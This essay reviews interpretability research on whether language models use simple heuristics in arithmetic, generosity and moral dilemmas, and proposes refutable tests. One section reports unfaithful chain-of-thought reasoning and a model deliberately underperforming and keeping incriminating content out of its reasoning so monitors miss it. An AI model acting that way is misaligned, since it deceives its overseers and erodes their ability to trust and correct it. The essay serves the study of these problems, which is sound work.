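Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to even numbers or to a particular remainder. No single pattern is enough to produce 158. But if one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180 and another promotes results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, and further patterns can narrow the choice. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general method or a memorized table of answers.

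This is good causal evidence, but these aren't heuristics in Gigerenzer's sense. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a rule based on simple cues that doesn't always give the correct answer, and calls a weighted combination of such rules "heuristic aggregation". The scheme with 4, 2 and 1 points fits that definition of aggregation, but Gigerenzer treats such a scheme as the main rival to a heuristic. The arithmetic models are also closer to weighing and adding than to take-the-best, because many neurons each make the right answer slightly more probable and no single neuron determines it.

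Later work partly supports the finding. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, word problems and computer code, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run fixed more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying those of random neurons fixed almost none. However, the activations came from layers where a probe can already read the answer, so the researchers may have just copied the answer. In the largest model, only 31 percent of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three forms.

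In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a more orderly method in two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues had studied and a close relative of a third. They found that the models represent numbers on a kind of spiral, made of circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models can then add by rotation, as we add hours on a clock. On a clock with ten hours, 6 plus 9 ends at 5, the last digit of 15. Interventions supported much of this account, but the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They also say the clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

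These may be two descriptions of some of the same neurons, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 also responds to one position on a ten-hour clock. Nikankin and colleagues think such repeating features are only part of the mechanism. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers still have no unified account of how models do arithmetic. If they disagree about how models solve a problem like 226 − 68, we should be cautious about claims to have found the rule behind a moral choice.

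### Generosity and peer pressure

Researchers have also begun to change the internal features that affect models' social choices. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing certain features predictably altered how much a model gave away in the dictator game. A steering direction from that game had similar effects in other games, including some where the other player could respond. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) applies similar methods to lotteries and the ultimatum game.

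The similar effects across games fit Gigerenzer's idea that one process can serve many social situations. But a direction that makes a model more generous could work by increasing the weight the model gives to other people's gains, so it doesn't show that the model follows a simple rule. Researchers could test for the equality heuristic by pushing harder along the direction and adding recipients. A model that divides equally should give away half to one recipient or two-thirds to two, and a harder push shouldn't take it past those shares. If it keeps giving more as the push gets stronger, the researchers have probably found a general tendency to give.

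*Not Just RLHF* (2026) is the study closest to the imitate-your-peers heuristic. In it, a model answered 400 questions after seeing four other agents' answers, some or all of which were wrong. When the researchers presented these answers as coming from a user, the model was strongly affected only if the agents were nearly unanimous. When they presented the answers in the assistant's own role, even a two-to-two split had a large effect. "Do what most of your peers do" predicts neither result, because it should take effect when three of the four agents agree and make no difference when they split evenly.

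The researchers also replaced activations under peer pressure at ten layers. The effect on the probability of the correct answer rose between layers 14 and 18 under both presentations, and they concluded that one circuit was responsible for both. This is some evidence for a shared circuit, but two different computations could take place in the same layers. The questions also had correct answers, so the model may have treated the other agents' answers as evidence. That would be less reasonable if the agents were only recommending a selfish choice.

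Some research on moral decisions doesn't intervene on internal states. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) varied who appeared in 20,000 dilemmas and estimated how much each kind of person affected a model's choice on average. The average effects for pregnant women and criminals differed by 22 percentage points. Such an average can hide a stopping rule. Suppose the injury decides half of all stories and who is alone decides the rest. Being alone might then have an effect of 0 points in the first half and 80 in the second, and the average of 40 would look like a moderate weight. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) records which neurons become active when a model reads moral questions, which can suggest hypotheses but can't show that those neurons affect the answer.

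None of these studies tests whether a model ignores a moral cue once another cue has decided.

### Several explanations for one network

A researcher who runs that test will have to decide which activations record the injury and how to read them, which brings back the problem of fitting an explanation after the fact. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. In their main example, the network learned to answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs was "yes". An agent that uses take-the-best must first do the same calculation to find out whether exactly one of two people is injured.

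A network could determine whether exactly one of two people is injured by checking that at least one is injured but not both. Or it could check whether A is injured and B isn't, or B is and A isn't. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network's activations, including some for each algorithm. When they started from the network's parts instead, they found 85 sets of neurons and connections that could each do the task alone. These sets had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000. In further experiments, larger networks usually had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

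These networks had only a few neurons per layer, so the result may not carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. They also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough for prediction or control. For Gigerenzer's theory, the explanations can differ on which of 85 sets of neurons compares the injuries, but they must agree on whether the other cues still count, because that distinguishes take-the-best from tallying.

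Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about the "map" that translates a network's activations into the steps of an algorithm. If the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, she can match almost any network to any algorithm that does the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the activations at each layer still contain everything about the input. A complicated enough map could then recover the whole story from the activations, work out what take-the-best would choose, and put in activations that lead to that answer, so the map would be using take-the-best even if the network was not.

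Sutter and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a complicated map, a simple algorithm for this task perfectly matched language models that had not yet been trained and could not do the task at all. The maps were scored on held-out examples, so testing on more examples of the same kind isn't enough to prevent such matches. Linear maps, which can only combine activations by weighting and adding them, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Allowing only linear maps would therefore help, but they could miss information that models may store in other ways.

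Even with a simple map, the result can depend on the researcher's other choices. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results vary with the pair of texts, the size of the part that researchers replace, and the measure of success.

### What a model writes about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought is much easier to read than their internal computations. But if an agent writes, "A is injured, so I don't need to consider the rest," that sentence is more like a person's account of her own decision than a record of the computation.

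Two studies at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show how far a model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced it. In one, from 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

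The same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. A researcher who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence, even if the model had just been following the professor's authority. Chen and colleagues found this by comparing answers with and without the hint, so behavioral tests can also expose unfaithful reasoning.

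Newer models may make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra deliberately did badly without OpenAI's monitors noticing. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, but says the results show a need for methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

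Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word. According to Fortune (2026), this alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models did all their reasoning out of sight. Their concern was not necessarily that Astra itself had become harder to monitor. If models do come to reason this way, researchers will depend more on internal tests, which require access to a model's activations.

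A chain of thought still matters, because the model uses what it has written as input when it answers. If a researcher changes "A is injured" to "B is injured" in the chain of thought and the model switches its answer to B, the written reasoning is part of the process that produces the answer. She would then need to run her tests on the chain of thought as well as on the original story.

### Making the test refutable

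To test whether an agent uses take-the-best, a researcher should write down the order of the cues and use linear probes to find the activations that record each one. She should settle both before she swaps any activations, and not change them after seeing the results. If she can't find a cue with a linear probe, she should say that the test can't be run, because a failed swap would only show that she had swapped the wrong activations.

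She also has to decide how small an effect must be to count as none. Changing almost any activation in a large network will shift the answer's probability slightly, so a prediction of exactly zero effect would almost always fail. She might allow changes of up to 0.2 in the log-odds, enough to raise a probability of 90 percent to about 92 percent.

She should test the weighted rule and tallying with the same maps, stories and swaps as take-the-best, then repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If take-the-best appears to fit that copy just as well, the fit comes from her method. The final test should use new kinds of stories, such as a nurse choosing between two patients, and combinations of swaps that she didn't use to find the activations.

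Suppose making A the one who is alone raises the log-odds by 1 when A is injured and by 4 when nobody is. Take-the-best predicted a rise of at most 0.2 when A is injured, and the weighted rule predicted equal rises in both cases, so both rules are wrong about this agent. The agent seems to give the second cue less weight when the first already favors someone. The researcher can propose that as a new rule, but she needs new stories and swaps to test it.
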